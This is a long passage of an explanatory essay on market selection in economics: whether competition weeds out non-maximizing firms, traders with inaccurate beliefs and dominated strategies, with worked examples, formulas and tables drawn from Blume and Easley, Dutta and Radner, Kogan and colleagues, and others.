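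Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the hoarding. Oprea points out in the 2014 supplement that cash in the account could vanish at any moment, so a player who wanted safer earnings should have withdrawn money sooner. Players who hoarded took more risk with their pay and earned less on average, apparently because they confused the account's survival with their own earnings. If business owners make the same mistake, the cautious firms in Dutta and Radner's argument would be easy to find.

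### How long the takeover takes

In Dutta and Radner's model, new firms enter every year, including some maximizers and some cautious firms. Every maximizer eventually fails, so the number of maximizers levels off when newcomers only replace the losses. The number of firms that never fail keeps rising, so maximizers eventually become a negligible fraction of the total.

Suppose one maximizer and one steady payer enter each year, each earning $2 million on average. The two kinds become equally common after about 400 years, and the maximizers fall below a tenth of all firms only after about 7,600 years. If average earnings are $0.5 million and the steady payer withdraws half of that, the two kinds become equally common within a few decades. The result therefore matters most in risky industries, where many firms fail early.

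Bankruptcy may also be less final than the model assumes. If investors can refinance a bankrupt firm cheaply, they will rescue a maximizer each time, and it will survive. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, in which case investors eventually give up. They also argue that a cautious firm that accumulates cash attracts buyers who would pay the money out. Unless takeovers are expensive, this threat limits how cautious an owner can be.

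### What each result counts as maximizing

In Blume and Easley's model, a profit maximizer gets the most revenue from its budget, and the owner decides separately how much to reinvest. In Dutta and Radner's simplest case, all firms with the same technology have the same distribution of earnings, and a maximizer differs from the others only in how much it pays out. Two factories could therefore both maximize profit by Blume and Easley's definition while only one does by Dutta and Radner's. Both results give an advantage to owners who take out less money, and in Blume and Easley's model, patient owners can drive out firms more efficient than their own.

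Dutta and Radner point out that Nelson and Winter treated profit as earnings, and that under this definition fully rational maximizers would win in Nelson and Winter's model too.

The models also differ in what happens to a weak firm. Without luck, it loses market share but never runs out of money. If earnings are random, it can go bankrupt suddenly, and past profits protect it only if the owner left them in the firm. But Dutta and Radner's firms do not affect one another's earnings, so prices do not fall as the survivors expand. Dutta and Radner also report preliminary work with competition in the product market, where maximizers were not certain to win or to fail. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley treat the bankruptcy result as a reason to doubt that markets select maximizers when earnings are random.

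### Counting firms or counting wealth

The answer can also depend on whether we count firms or add up their wealth. Suppose 80 firms start with $1 million each, and every year each firm puts all its money into its own project, which is equally likely to triple the money or lose it all. Another 80 firms with $1 million each leave their money in the bank at no interest. After three years, about 10 of the gamblers remain, with $27 million each. The cautious firms make up 89 percent of the survivors, but the gamblers hold 77 percent of the wealth. If the gamblers continue, they will almost certainly all be gone within another ten years.

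In *Survival and the art of profit maximization*, Dutta and Sundaram (2001) found that this split can last in a model where agents meet at random and risk bankruptcy at each meeting. Some agents maximize their expected profit from each meeting, and others maximize their chance of surviving it. The survival maximizers always make up more than half of the population, and sometimes nearly all of it. Yet the profit maximizers hold at least half of the wealth, and can hold nearly all of it.

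In Dutta and Radner's model, comparing firms by their capital does not favor the profit maximizers. Their capital never exceeds a fixed level, while that of the firms that last keeps growing. The maximizers' owners have withdrawn their money, so it no longer counts as the firms' capital.

An economist who wants to describe the typical firm should count every firm equally. Large firms matter more for predicting prices and total output, so a few large firms that maximize profits could make the standard theory's predictions accurate even if most firms in the market do not.

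## When markets favor traders with accurate beliefs

Economists have also made the selection argument about investors. In 1964 Paul Cootner wrote that if some traders consistently forecast stock prices better than others, they would grow richer, their forecasts would carry more weight, and prices would move closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, note that nobody formally investigated this argument until fairly recently. They coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets shift resources toward agents who decide rationally or hold accurate beliefs, until only those agents matter. A version of this claim has been proved for traders, though not for firms, under strong assumptions.

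### How bets turn beliefs into a price

The main assumption is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible future state and so can trade on every disagreement. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, either A or B happens each period. An A ticket pays $1 if A happens and nothing otherwise, and a B ticket does the reverse. Economists call such tickets Arrow securities. Trader i always believes that A has probability p<sub>i</sub>. All traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor.

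Such a trader saves a fixed fraction of her wealth. Let q be the price of an A ticket, so that a B ticket costs 1 − q. If she spends a fraction a of her savings on A tickets, she wants to maximize

$$p_i\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

The logarithms separate a from the prices, so the prices don't affect her choice. The best a is p<sub>i</sub>, so she divides her savings in proportion to her beliefs.

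Whichever state occurs, the winning tickets pay out exactly what everyone invested. The price of an A ticket must therefore equal the fraction of all invested money that traders spend on A. If x<sub>i</sub> is trader i's share of total wealth, then

$$q = \sum_i x_i\,p_i$$

The price is thus an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A happens, each dollar spent on A tickets returns 1/q dollars, and trader i's new share is

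$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{p_i}{q}$$

This is also Bayes' rule. Someone who gives model i a probability of x<sub>i</sub> and then sees A happen should multiply that probability by the chance of A under that model, and divide by the average chance of A across all the models. Blume and Easley therefore call the market a Bayesian learner, although no trader in it learns anything. If two equally rich traders give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the price is 0.55. After A happens once, the price rises to 0.5545 because the first trader now has 54.5 percent of the wealth.

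Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated a market of 100 such traders, who began with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs. After A happened in 10 of 15 periods, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with every probability equally likely and seen the same 15 results.

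They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. A forecast's score is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The market's total score can exceed any trader's by at most log(1/x), where x is the trader's initial share of wealth. In a market of 100 equally rich traders, the market's total score can therefore exceed the best trader's by at most about 4.6, however long the market runs.

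### How fast a mistaken trader loses

The speed depends on relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief lies from the true probabilities. If A really has probability p, the relative entropy of trader i's belief is

$$I(p_i) = p\log\frac{p}{p_i} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_i}$$

The relative entropy I(p<sub>i</sub>) is zero only if p<sub>i</sub> equals p. The logarithm of the ratio of trader i's wealth to trader j's changes by log(p<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>j</sub>) when A happens and by log((1−p<sub>i</sub>)/(1−p<sub>j</sub>)) when B happens. The average change is I(p<sub>j</sub>) − I(p<sub>i</sub>), so the trader with the lower relative entropy gains on the other at a steady average rate.

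The table compares mistaken traders with an equally patient one who knows the true probability, 0.6:

| Belief | Relative entropy | Periods for relative wealth to halve, on average | Chance of being ahead after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 3,300 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 136 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.0201 | 34 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.0811 | 9 | 2% |

Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error, so traders lose wealth share quickly when their errors are large and very slowly when they are small. If each period is a year, a trader who is wrong by one percentage point won't be driven out of the market within a lifetime.

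### Patience can beat accuracy

When traders differ in patience, accuracy is only part of what matters. Let β<sub>i</sub> be trader i's discount factor, which is higher for more patient traders. Blume and Easley define her survival index as

$$s_i = \log\beta_i - I(p_i)$$

They prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption goes to zero over time.

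To see why, consider a particular history of As and Bs up to period t. Let P<sub>i</sub> be the probability trader i gave to that history, and u<sub>i</sub> the benefit she would get from one more dollar of consumption at the end of it. In a complete market she can buy consumption in any history, and she buys it until β<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>P<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> is proportional to the price. All traders face the same prices, so for any two of them

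$$\frac{u_i}{u_j} = K\,\frac{\beta_j^{\,t}\,P_j}{\beta_i^{\,t}\,P_i}$$

where K is a constant. If we take logarithms and divide by t, the right-hand side approaches s<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>. If j has the higher index, the ratio on the left therefore grows without limit. As with the owners of firms, this can happen only if i's consumption goes to zero.

Attitudes to risk don't affect this result because they change only how u depends on consumption. The curve has a different shape for cautious and reckless traders, but for all of them an extra dollar becomes extremely valuable only when consumption is close to zero. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, notes that risk attitudes still affect the speed of selection, because less risk-averse traders bet more aggressively. Suppose the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where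 a higher γ means more aversion to risk. The trader who believes 0.5 then loses half her relative consumption about every 34γ periods, which is about 17 periods if γ is one-half for both traders and about 138 if it is 4.

A trader can maximize her expected utility perfectly, given what she believes, and still trade away everything she has. Blume and Easley explain that a trader who is sure the probability of A is 0.5 is also sure that A will happen in half of all periods in the long run. She considers a future in which it happens 60 percent of the time impossible, so she gladly sells her consumption in that future to someone who disagrees. In their example that future does occur, and she is left with nothing.

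Now suppose the accurate trader's discount factor is 0.95 and the mistaken trader's is 0.97. Their indices are −0.0513 and −0.0506, so the mistaken trader wins and the price of an A ticket converges to 0.5, even though the other trader's beliefs are accurate. She wins because she saves more. But her advantage is so small that her relative wealth takes about 990 periods to double on average, and luck typically matters more than the advantage for roughly the first 80,000 periods.

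### When nobody is right

If all traders are equally patient but mistaken, the one with the lowest relative entropy eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the price converges to her belief. Selection can then make prices less accurate. Suppose two equally rich traders believe 0.5 and 0.68 when the truth is 0.6. The price starts at 0.59 because their errors nearly cancel. But the second trader has the lower relative entropy, 0.014 against 0.020, so the price eventually settles at 0.68.

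Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish three ways in which a market can predict well: it can balance traders' different beliefs, select the more accurate traders, or let people learn from prices what others know. As the example shows, selection can destroy a balance that made the market predict well. Evidence that a few people set prices doesn't settle which process is at work. According to the Jerusalem Post, a study of Polymarket, an online prediction market, found that about 3 percent of traders accounted for most of the adjustment of prices to new information. These traders tended to react to news first, so their influence may come from better information rather than from money won in earlier bets.

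Two traders can also be equally wrong. If the truth is 0.5 and they believe 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio of their wealth is equally likely to rise or fall by a factor of 1.5 each period. This is Borel's coin-tossing game again. Each trader will at times own more than 99 percent of the wealth, but neither is permanently driven out. The price keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6, and after 10,000 periods the chance that it is within 0.05 of the truth is about 2 percent.

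Massari adds a third trader to this kind of market, who always copies whichever of the others has done best so far. The copier's share of wealth shrinks toward zero, even if trading costs nothing. She switches only after a new leader has pulled ahead, so in our example she misses the gain that changed the lead and falls behind the leader by a factor of 1.5 each time. If she starts level with the leader, after ten changes she has less than 2 percent of the leader's wealth. Alchian expected imitation to spread successful behavior, but here the leaders succeed by luck, and copying them ruins the copier.

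Massari's general result explains why comparing traders two at a time can miss this. When traders are equally patient, a trader vanishes if and only if her beliefs are less accurate than the forecasts of a Bayesian who treats each trader's beliefs as a possible model. The copier's beliefs are less accurate than these combined forecasts, which market prices resemble even when utility isn't logarithmic.

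### Saving and learning

Early results on market selection were less favorable to accurate traders. In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. If everyone saves the same fraction, the trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth wins. But suppose a trader knows that one of two outcomes has probability 0.6 and, out of habit or caution, splits her savings evenly between them. Her wealth grows only as fast as if she believed the probability was 0.5 and bet accordingly. A rival who wrongly believes it is 0.65 and bets accordingly will drive her out of the market.

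Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and reached the opposite conclusion. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and the others disappear. So an accurate trader whose portfolio grows too slowly must compensate by saving more. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any efficient allocation of consumption in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. The result can fail if markets are incomplete or the economy grows too fast.

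Traders can also learn. A Bayesian trader starts with a set of models and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as results come in. If her set is finite and includes the truth, her wealth never falls below a fixed fraction of what she would have if she had known the truth from the start. This is because her wealth always equals what she would have if she had divided her money among the models in proportion to their initial probabilities and invested each part according to its model. If the true model had an initial probability of one-quarter, she always has at least a quarter of the wealth of an informed trader who started with the same amount.

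A trader who considers a continuous range of models loses more from her ignorance, and the loss depends on how many parameters she has to estimate. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and B and C are equally likely. One Bayesian knows this and estimates only the probability of A. A second estimates the probabilities of A and B separately. Both eventually learn the truth, but the second learns more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that she vanishes as a result.

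Estimating d parameters over t periods reduces the logarithm of a trader's wealth by about (d/2) log t. The second trader has one extra parameter to estimate, so their relative wealth shrinks roughly as 1/√t. It halves between period 1,000 and period 4,000, and halves again by period 16,000. The market here favors the trader who happened to make a correct assumption over the one who estimated the parameter from data.

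### Regret

Computer scientists usually judge learning methods without assuming that the learner has the right model, or even that fixed probabilities exist. They measure regret, which in this market is the logarithm of how many times richer a trader would have been if she had used the best fixed split of her money, chosen with hindsight. Suppose A happens in 60 of 100 periods. The best fixed split was to put 60 percent on A. A trader who always put 50 percent on A has a regret of 2.01, because the best split would have made her e<sup>2.01</sup>, or 7.5, times richer.

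Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, connect regret to market selection with a short equation. If W<sub>n</sub> and W<sub>m</sub> are the wealth of two traders and R<sub>n</sub> and R<sub>m</sub> their regret, then at any time

$$\log\frac{W_n}{W_m} = R_m - R_n + \text{a constant}$$

The constant depends only on the traders' initial wealth. The equation holds because both traders face the same prices and the same best rule in hindsight, so these cancel when we compare the two. A trader therefore survives only if her regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's. "Survives" here means that her share stays above some positive level. This standard is stricter than not vanishing, and the two equally mistaken traders fail it.

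A "no-regret" algorithm guarantees that regret per period goes to zero, whatever happens. This isn't enough to survive, although it is the usual standard of success in computer science. Suppose that after T periods one algorithm has a regret of log T and another has 2 log T. After 1,000 periods, their average regret is only 0.007 and 0.014 per period, but if they started with equal wealth, the second now has a thousandth as much as the first.

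Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the results never match them exactly. But her expected regret stays at about 0.5 in a two-state market, however long the market lasts. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian trader whose finite set of models includes the true one also has bounded expected regret. Such a trader therefore drives out any algorithm whose regret keeps growing, including good no-regret algorithms.

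### How fragile the Bayesian's advantage is

If the truth is not among the Bayesian's models, she becomes certain of the closest one and loses a little in every period. Her regret grows in proportion to time, and she vanishes in competition with any no-regret learner. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. She still held at least half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 periods, because she settled on 0.8 quickly while her rival was still experimenting. In the second half of the million-period run, the rival held almost all the wealth. The rival's options in the simulation included 0.7, but the theorem doesn't require this, and some no-regret algorithms need no list of models at all.

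A small error can take a very long time to matter. If the Bayesian's best model is wrong by ε and her rival's regret grows as √T, she can hold more than half the wealth for up to about 1/(4ε<sup>4</sup>) periods. That is 2,500 periods for an error of 10 percentage points, but 25 million for an error of one point.

Mistakes in updating can be just as costly. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who has the right model but is equally likely to give her previous beliefs slightly too much weight or slightly too little. These errors don't cancel, because overweighting her accumulated evidence by 10 percent once and underweighting it by 10 percent once multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. At that rate she loses half of what she has learned after about 140 periods, so she never settles on the truth and her regret keeps growing.

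A change in the true probabilities also hurts a Bayesian who has become too sure of herself. Suppose she considers only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the true one is 0.6 for 1,000 periods and then 0.4. After the change, she needs about 1,000 more periods to consider 0.4 as likely as 0.6. Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount to every model's probability after each update, so that none becomes negligible. They also suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

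Because wealth shares follow Bayes' rule, a market of traders with fixed beliefs has the same weakness. After 1,000 periods in which the true probability is 0.6, a trader who believes 0.4 typically has about 10<sup>−35</sup> times the wealth of one who believes 0.6. If the true probability then changes to 0.4, she has practically nothing left to bet with.

More cautious betting keeps money spread among different beliefs for longer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had each of their 100 traders bet a fifth of the amount that logarithmic utility prescribes, the price reflected recent results more than old ones, with each period counting about 4 percent less than the next. Such a market would adapt faster to a change, but when the true probability stayed at 0.5, its price kept fluctuating instead of settling there.

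## When traders with wrong beliefs survive

Accurate traders are sure to drive out mistaken ones only if traders can bet on every disagreement, the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and everyone is equally patient. The theorem also assumes standard preferences, under which people add up the expected benefits of consuming in each period and give less weight to later periods. The survival index implies that a mistaken trader can win by being more patient. If one of the other assumptions fails, she may win without extra patience.

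### Optimists who save more

Blume and Easley give an example of an incomplete market, in which traders can invest only in one asset that returns $2 for every dollar. One trader knows this. Another is certain each time that it will return $3, and never learns from the results. Suppose, as before, that the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. A trader who always expects a return of R saves a constant fraction s of her wealth, so she expects her consumption to grow by a factor of sR each period. The planning condition that applied to the owners of firms then becomes βR(sR)<sup>−γ</sup> = 1, or

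$$s = \beta^{1/\gamma}\,R^{1/\gamma-1}$$

In the example, γ is 1/2 and β² is 1/8, so s is R/8. The accurate trader saves 25 percent of her wealth and the optimist saves 37.5 percent. Both get $2 back for each dollar, so the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to her rival's every period. If they are level at date 1, the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth at date t is

$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^{\,t-1}}$$

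That is 16 percent at date 5 and 1.7 percent at date 11.

The accurate trader knows that the optimist is wrong but cannot profit from it, because they both want to buy the same asset. If she could sell tickets that pay $1 whenever the asset returns $3, the optimist would buy them, and she would never have to pay out. Blume and Easley note that in a more complicated version of the example, adding such bets drives the optimist out of the market.

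They also admit that the example is contrived, and its result depends heavily on γ. If γ is 2, people who expect a higher return save less because they feel they can afford to consume more now. The optimist then saves 18 percent less than the accurate trader and loses. A pessimist who expected only $1.50 would save 15 percent more and win. So when people cannot bet on their disagreements, wealth may go to those whose mistaken beliefs lead them to save more.

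Other incomplete markets give similar results. Blume and Easley report an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which people can hold only money and one risky asset, and a patient trader with correct beliefs vanishes. Someone often vanishes in that model, but beliefs don't determine who. Rieger's *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2018) simulates an economy in which households can borrow only against collateral, and those with non-rational expectations survive. One likely reason is that they can't pledge their future income, so they can't lose it on bad bets.

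### Growth brings back attitudes to risk

In an economy with limited resources, attitudes to risk affect only how fast selection works. In a growing economy, they also help to determine who wins. If total consumption grows at a rate g, a trader who keeps the same share of it gets richer, and the benefit she gets from an extra dollar falls at the rate γg. The survival index then becomes

$$\log\beta_i - I(p_i) - \gamma_i\,g$$

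A trader with a high γ has less reason to save for a future in which she will be rich anyway, so she consumes more now and falls behind. As Blume and Easley point out, the same would happen in an economy with no risk, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name for γ here.

Suppose the economy grows 2 percent a year and the traders make one bet a year on an event with a probability of 0.6. A trader who believes the probability is 0.55 has a relative entropy of 0.0051. She drives out an equally patient trader with accurate beliefs if her γ is lower by more than 0.26, for instance 2.7 against 3. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise found that when investors' preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate. When their preferences are identical, investors with wrong beliefs lose, but Yan's calibrations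 suggest that the process is "excessively slow".

*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) proves that when traders differ only in their beliefs, the theorem holds even in a growing economy, as long as relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits. If risk aversion can rise indefinitely, mistaken traders may survive.

To see why, suppose the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to e<sup>−c/10,000</sup>, where c is annual consumption in dollars, so it falls by the same percentage with every additional $10,000. Selection makes this benefit grow for the trader with wrong beliefs, relative to the accurate trader, at a rate equal to the relative entropy, say 0.02 a year. For that to happen, the gap between their annual consumption needs to widen by only $200 each year. After 500 years, the accurate trader consumes $100,000 a year more than her rival. But if their total consumption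 started at $100,000 a year and grew by 2 percent annually, it would by then be about $2 billion a year, and each would consume almost exactly half.

These preferences are hard to believe because they imply that people's reluctance to risk 1 percent of their consumption grows without limit as they get richer. Bounded risk aversion seems more realistic. However, Kogan and colleagues note that the theorem can fail for preferences arbitrarily close to the usual ones, so it is less robust than it looks.

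Which traders survive also depends on how they learn from public information. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studied traders who all see a signal about the economy's growth but disagree about how informative it is. A trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it too much, if dismissing it is the smaller error.

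### When neither side can eliminate the other

In the standard theory, γ measures both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Economists can separate the two with "recursive" preferences, in which γ measures only the dislike of risk and a second number, ρ, measures the dislike of uneven consumption. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) found that under these preferences, less accurate traders can coexist with more accurate ones, or even drive them out, for a broad range of plausible values.

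QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture that works through Borovička's model, gives formulas for how fast each trader's wealth grows. Suppose one trader is accurate and the other overestimates the economy's annual growth by half a percentage point. The standard deviation of growth is 2 points and ρ is 0.67. The outcome depends on how much both of them dislike risk:

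| Risk aversion γ | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

The standard theory requires γ to equal ρ, which puts it in the second row. To see why both traders survive in the third row, suppose γ is 5 and the optimist has lost nearly everything. She borrows to hold 3.5 times her wealth in stocks. The extra stock return adds 0.50 percentage points a year to her wealth's growth relative to the accurate trader's, and her portfolio's volatility subtracts 0.22 points. She also saves more because she expects high returns, which adds 0.55 points. Her wealth therefore grows 0.83 points a year faster than the accurate trader's, and she recovers.

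If the accurate trader has instead lost nearly everything, the optimist's demand makes stocks so expensive that they return less on average than a riskless loan. The accurate trader sells them short, and her wealth grows about 0.79 points faster. Each trader therefore does better when the other sets the prices.

Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, show that this can also happen when traders follow rules of thumb that respond to prices. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5. One trader correctly bets half her money on it when a ticket costs 0.3, but bets 70 percent when a ticket costs 0.7. The other correctly bets half at 0.7, but only 30 percent at 0.3. Each bets badly at the price she would set if she owned everything, and the other bets correctly at that price, so neither can take over.

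### Do reckless traders survive as a group?

Some economists have argued that "noise traders", who treat worthless information as useful, can survive. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, argued that they can earn more on average than rational investors. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. One always costs $1, and the price of the other depends on demand. Investors buy when young and sell when old. A rational investor who buys the second asset cheaply may have to sell it when the next generation of noise traders is even more pessimistic. That risk makes rational investors buy less of the asset, which lowers its price and raises its average return.

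Suppose noise traders overestimate the asset's future price by m on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Their average return then exceeds that of rational investors by

$$m - \frac{m^2+\sigma^2}{K}$$

where K is larger when investors are more averse to risk, when there are more noise traders, and when σ is larger. Optimism helps noise traders because they hold more of the asset that pays for risk. But it also pushes up the price they pay, and because they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying, they tend to buy high and sell low. If σ is $0.20 and K is $0.60, they earn more than rational investors when m is between about 8 and 52 cents.

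De Long and colleagues warned against concluding that noise traders would survive, since people with a high average return could still be poor "virtually for certain". But in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues argued that traders who misjudge how much returns vary, but do not affect prices, can come to hold most of the wealth. Part of their argument, which Blume and Easley quote, is that bad luck may ruin individual noise traders without ruining noise traders as a group.

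Blume and Easley answer with a betting game. Each trader has her own coin, which lands heads with a probability of, say, 0.6, and she doubles whatever she puts on the correct side. With logarithmic utility, an accurate trader puts 60 percent of her money on heads, and an overconfident one who believes the probability is 0.8 puts 80 percent there. If we ignore consumption, which takes the same fraction from both, the results are:

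| | Accurate trader | Overconfident trader |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after heads | multiplied by 1.2 | multiplied by 1.6 |
| Wealth after tails | multiplied by 0.8 | multiplied by 0.4 |
| Average result of $1 after 100 tosses | $50 | $84,000 |
| Result of $1 after exactly 60 heads in 100 | $7.49 | $0.0002 |

The overconfident trader has far higher average final wealth, but she almost always ends up with nearly nothing. More than 90% of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 61,000 such traders who get at least 80 heads.

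A large enough group will include some of these lucky people. If 1,000 overconfident traders each start with $1, after 100 tosses they are very likely to have more money in total than 1,000 accurate traders. After 1,000 tosses, however, the overconfident traders will very probably have less than $1 in total. The group would have to grow exponentially with the number of tosses to stay ahead.

This is why the order of the two limits matters. Let A be the total wealth of N accurate traders and B that of N overconfident ones, after t tosses. Then

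$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{A}{B}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{N\to\infty}\,\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{A}{B}=\infty$$

The first calculation assumes infinitely many traders and then lets time pass. Blume and Easley argue for the second, because real markets have a finite number of traders and we want to know what eventually happens to them. They are right about the long run, but the example also shows that a group of reckless traders can stay ahead for a long time.

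A better argument for overconfidence is that accurate traders may be too cautious to grow quickly, but they can still outgrow overconfident traders by saving more. If γ is 4, an accurate trader puts only 53 percent on heads, while one who believes the probability of heads is 0.835 puts 60 percent there and earns the highest possible growth on what she invests. But the accurate trader saves about 5 percent more of her wealth each round, so she gains about 4 percent a round on her overconfident rival.

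### Moving prices with almost no money

A trader with mistaken beliefs may still affect prices long after she has lost most of her money. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2003), Kogan, Ross and colleagues consider two traders with logarithmic utility who own equal shares of a stock that pays off only once, after 400 years. The expected payoff grows by 12 percent a year, but one trader thinks it is shrinking by about 1 percent a year. After 100 years, this pessimist typically has less than a hundred-billionth of the wealth. Yet in a wide range of cases, the stock's price is about five times as volatile as it would be if both traders had accurate beliefs.

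The pessimist has spent her money on bets that pay if the stock turns out to be nearly worthless. This is extremely unlikely, but if it happened, everyone would be so poor that an extra dollar would be enormously valuable. The prices of these bets therefore have a large effect on the price of the stock. In the model, the pessimist's influence lasts for about the first third of the 400 years.

This example requires a huge error and people who wait centuries before consuming anything. Kogan and colleagues (2009) study a model in which people consume throughout. They find that mistaken traders lose their long-run influence on the prices of Arrow securities if relative risk aversion is bounded. If it is unbounded, a trader's influence depends on how much her share of consumption fluctuates rather than on how large that share is.

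Traders can also survive without affecting prices. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie on traders who dislike unknown odds and judge each investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, these traders can avoid all bets and keep their wealth, while traders with accurate beliefs set the prices. If the whole economy is risky, they do not survive competition with traders whose beliefs are accurate.

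### New traders with old mistakes

In most of these models the same traders live forever, but real markets keep attracting new ones. In De Long and colleagues' model, newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. If dividends are risky and people switch strategies slowly, noise traders never die out. But if newcomers also consider the risk, noise traders lose influence.

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, uses the replicator equation to study a market with disciplined traders and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Let x be the share of disciplined traders and k the extra cost of trading in a disciplined way. If the two types are otherwise alike, the difference in their payoffs is

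$$f_R - f_N = b\,(1-x) - d\,x - k$$

b measures how much disciplined traders gain from other people's mistakes, and d measures how much the others gain when disciplined traders keep prices sensible and make trading easier. The two groups' payoffs are equal when x, the share of disciplined traders, is (b − k)/(b + d). With Zhang's values of 1 for b, 0.6 for d and 0.4 for k, the market settles at 37.5 percent disciplined traders, whatever mix it starts with.

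Zhang suggests that algorithmic and AI-based trading lowers k. If k falls to zero, the disciplined share rises to 62.5 percent. Undisciplined traders would disappear only if disciplined trading became cheaper than undisciplined trading by at least 0.6. But if many automated traders use similar data and models, they may interfere with each other, and b and d could become negative. The mixture is then unstable, and whichever type starts above a certain share takes over.

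Zhang's model shows that coexistence is possible, but Zhang largely assumes the reason for it by choosing the payoffs directly instead of deriving them from prices or estimating them from data. In the complete market with logarithmic utility, by contrast, an accurate trader's average advantage doesn't depend on her share of the wealth, so in Zhang's terms b + d is zero and no mixture is stable. Blume and Easley had already complained in 2008 that papers on learning in markets often used the replicator equation without a good reason.

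### A market where the theorem would apply

For the theorem to apply to a stock market, investors would have to be able to bet on every possible future level of every company's profits, and to bet income they have not yet earned. They would also have to predict prices correctly in each case. No new investors could enter, bringing more money and more mistakes. At least one investor would have to know the true probabilities or be able to learn them, and information would have to be free. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders survive.

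A market in small, frequent bets comes much closer. Suppose the same professionals bet every day on whether it will rain tomorrow and keep their winnings in the market. If the true probability is always 0.6 and one of them believes it is 0.5, the logarithm of her wealth relative to an accurate trader's falls by about 7.3 a year. An annual discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would offset only about 0.02 of that, and a year's economic growth would matter just as little.

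When investors bet on the growth of the whole economy, the proportions are reversed. In QuantEcon's calculation for standard preferences, an investor who overestimates annual growth by a tenth of its standard deviation falls behind by only 0.005 a year on the same scale. If she starts level with an equally patient investor whose beliefs are accurate, she still has about a 24 percent chance of being ahead after 200 years. If she had the higher discount factor, she would eventually win.

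## Strategies that are always worse can survive

A trader with wrong beliefs can still get lucky, but a strictly dominated strategy does worse than some alternative whatever other players do. People can avoid such a strategy without forecasting anything, so avoiding it is about the least that rationality requires. If selection produces behavior that looks rational, it should at least eliminate these strategies.

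The best-known example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does, so cooperating is strictly dominated.

### Why the replicator equation eliminates them

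Suppose the players in a large population meet at random, and the share of each strategy follows the replicator equation. For cooperators and defectors, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_C}{x_D} = f_C - f_D = -0.2$$

The ratio halves about every 3.5 units of time, so cooperation dies out.

In most games, the gap between two strategies' payoffs depends on what everyone else is doing. But if strategy i always earns less than strategy j, and payoffs change continuously with the shares, the gap never falls below some ε > 0. The ratio of i's share to j's then falls at least as fast as e<sup>−εt</sup>. Since j's share can't exceed 1, i's share must go to zero. This holds as long as some people use j at the start.

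Akin's *Domination or Equilibrium* (1980) obtained this result for the replicator equation. Samuelson and Zhang's *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (1992) extended it to a broad class of models in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster in percentage terms.

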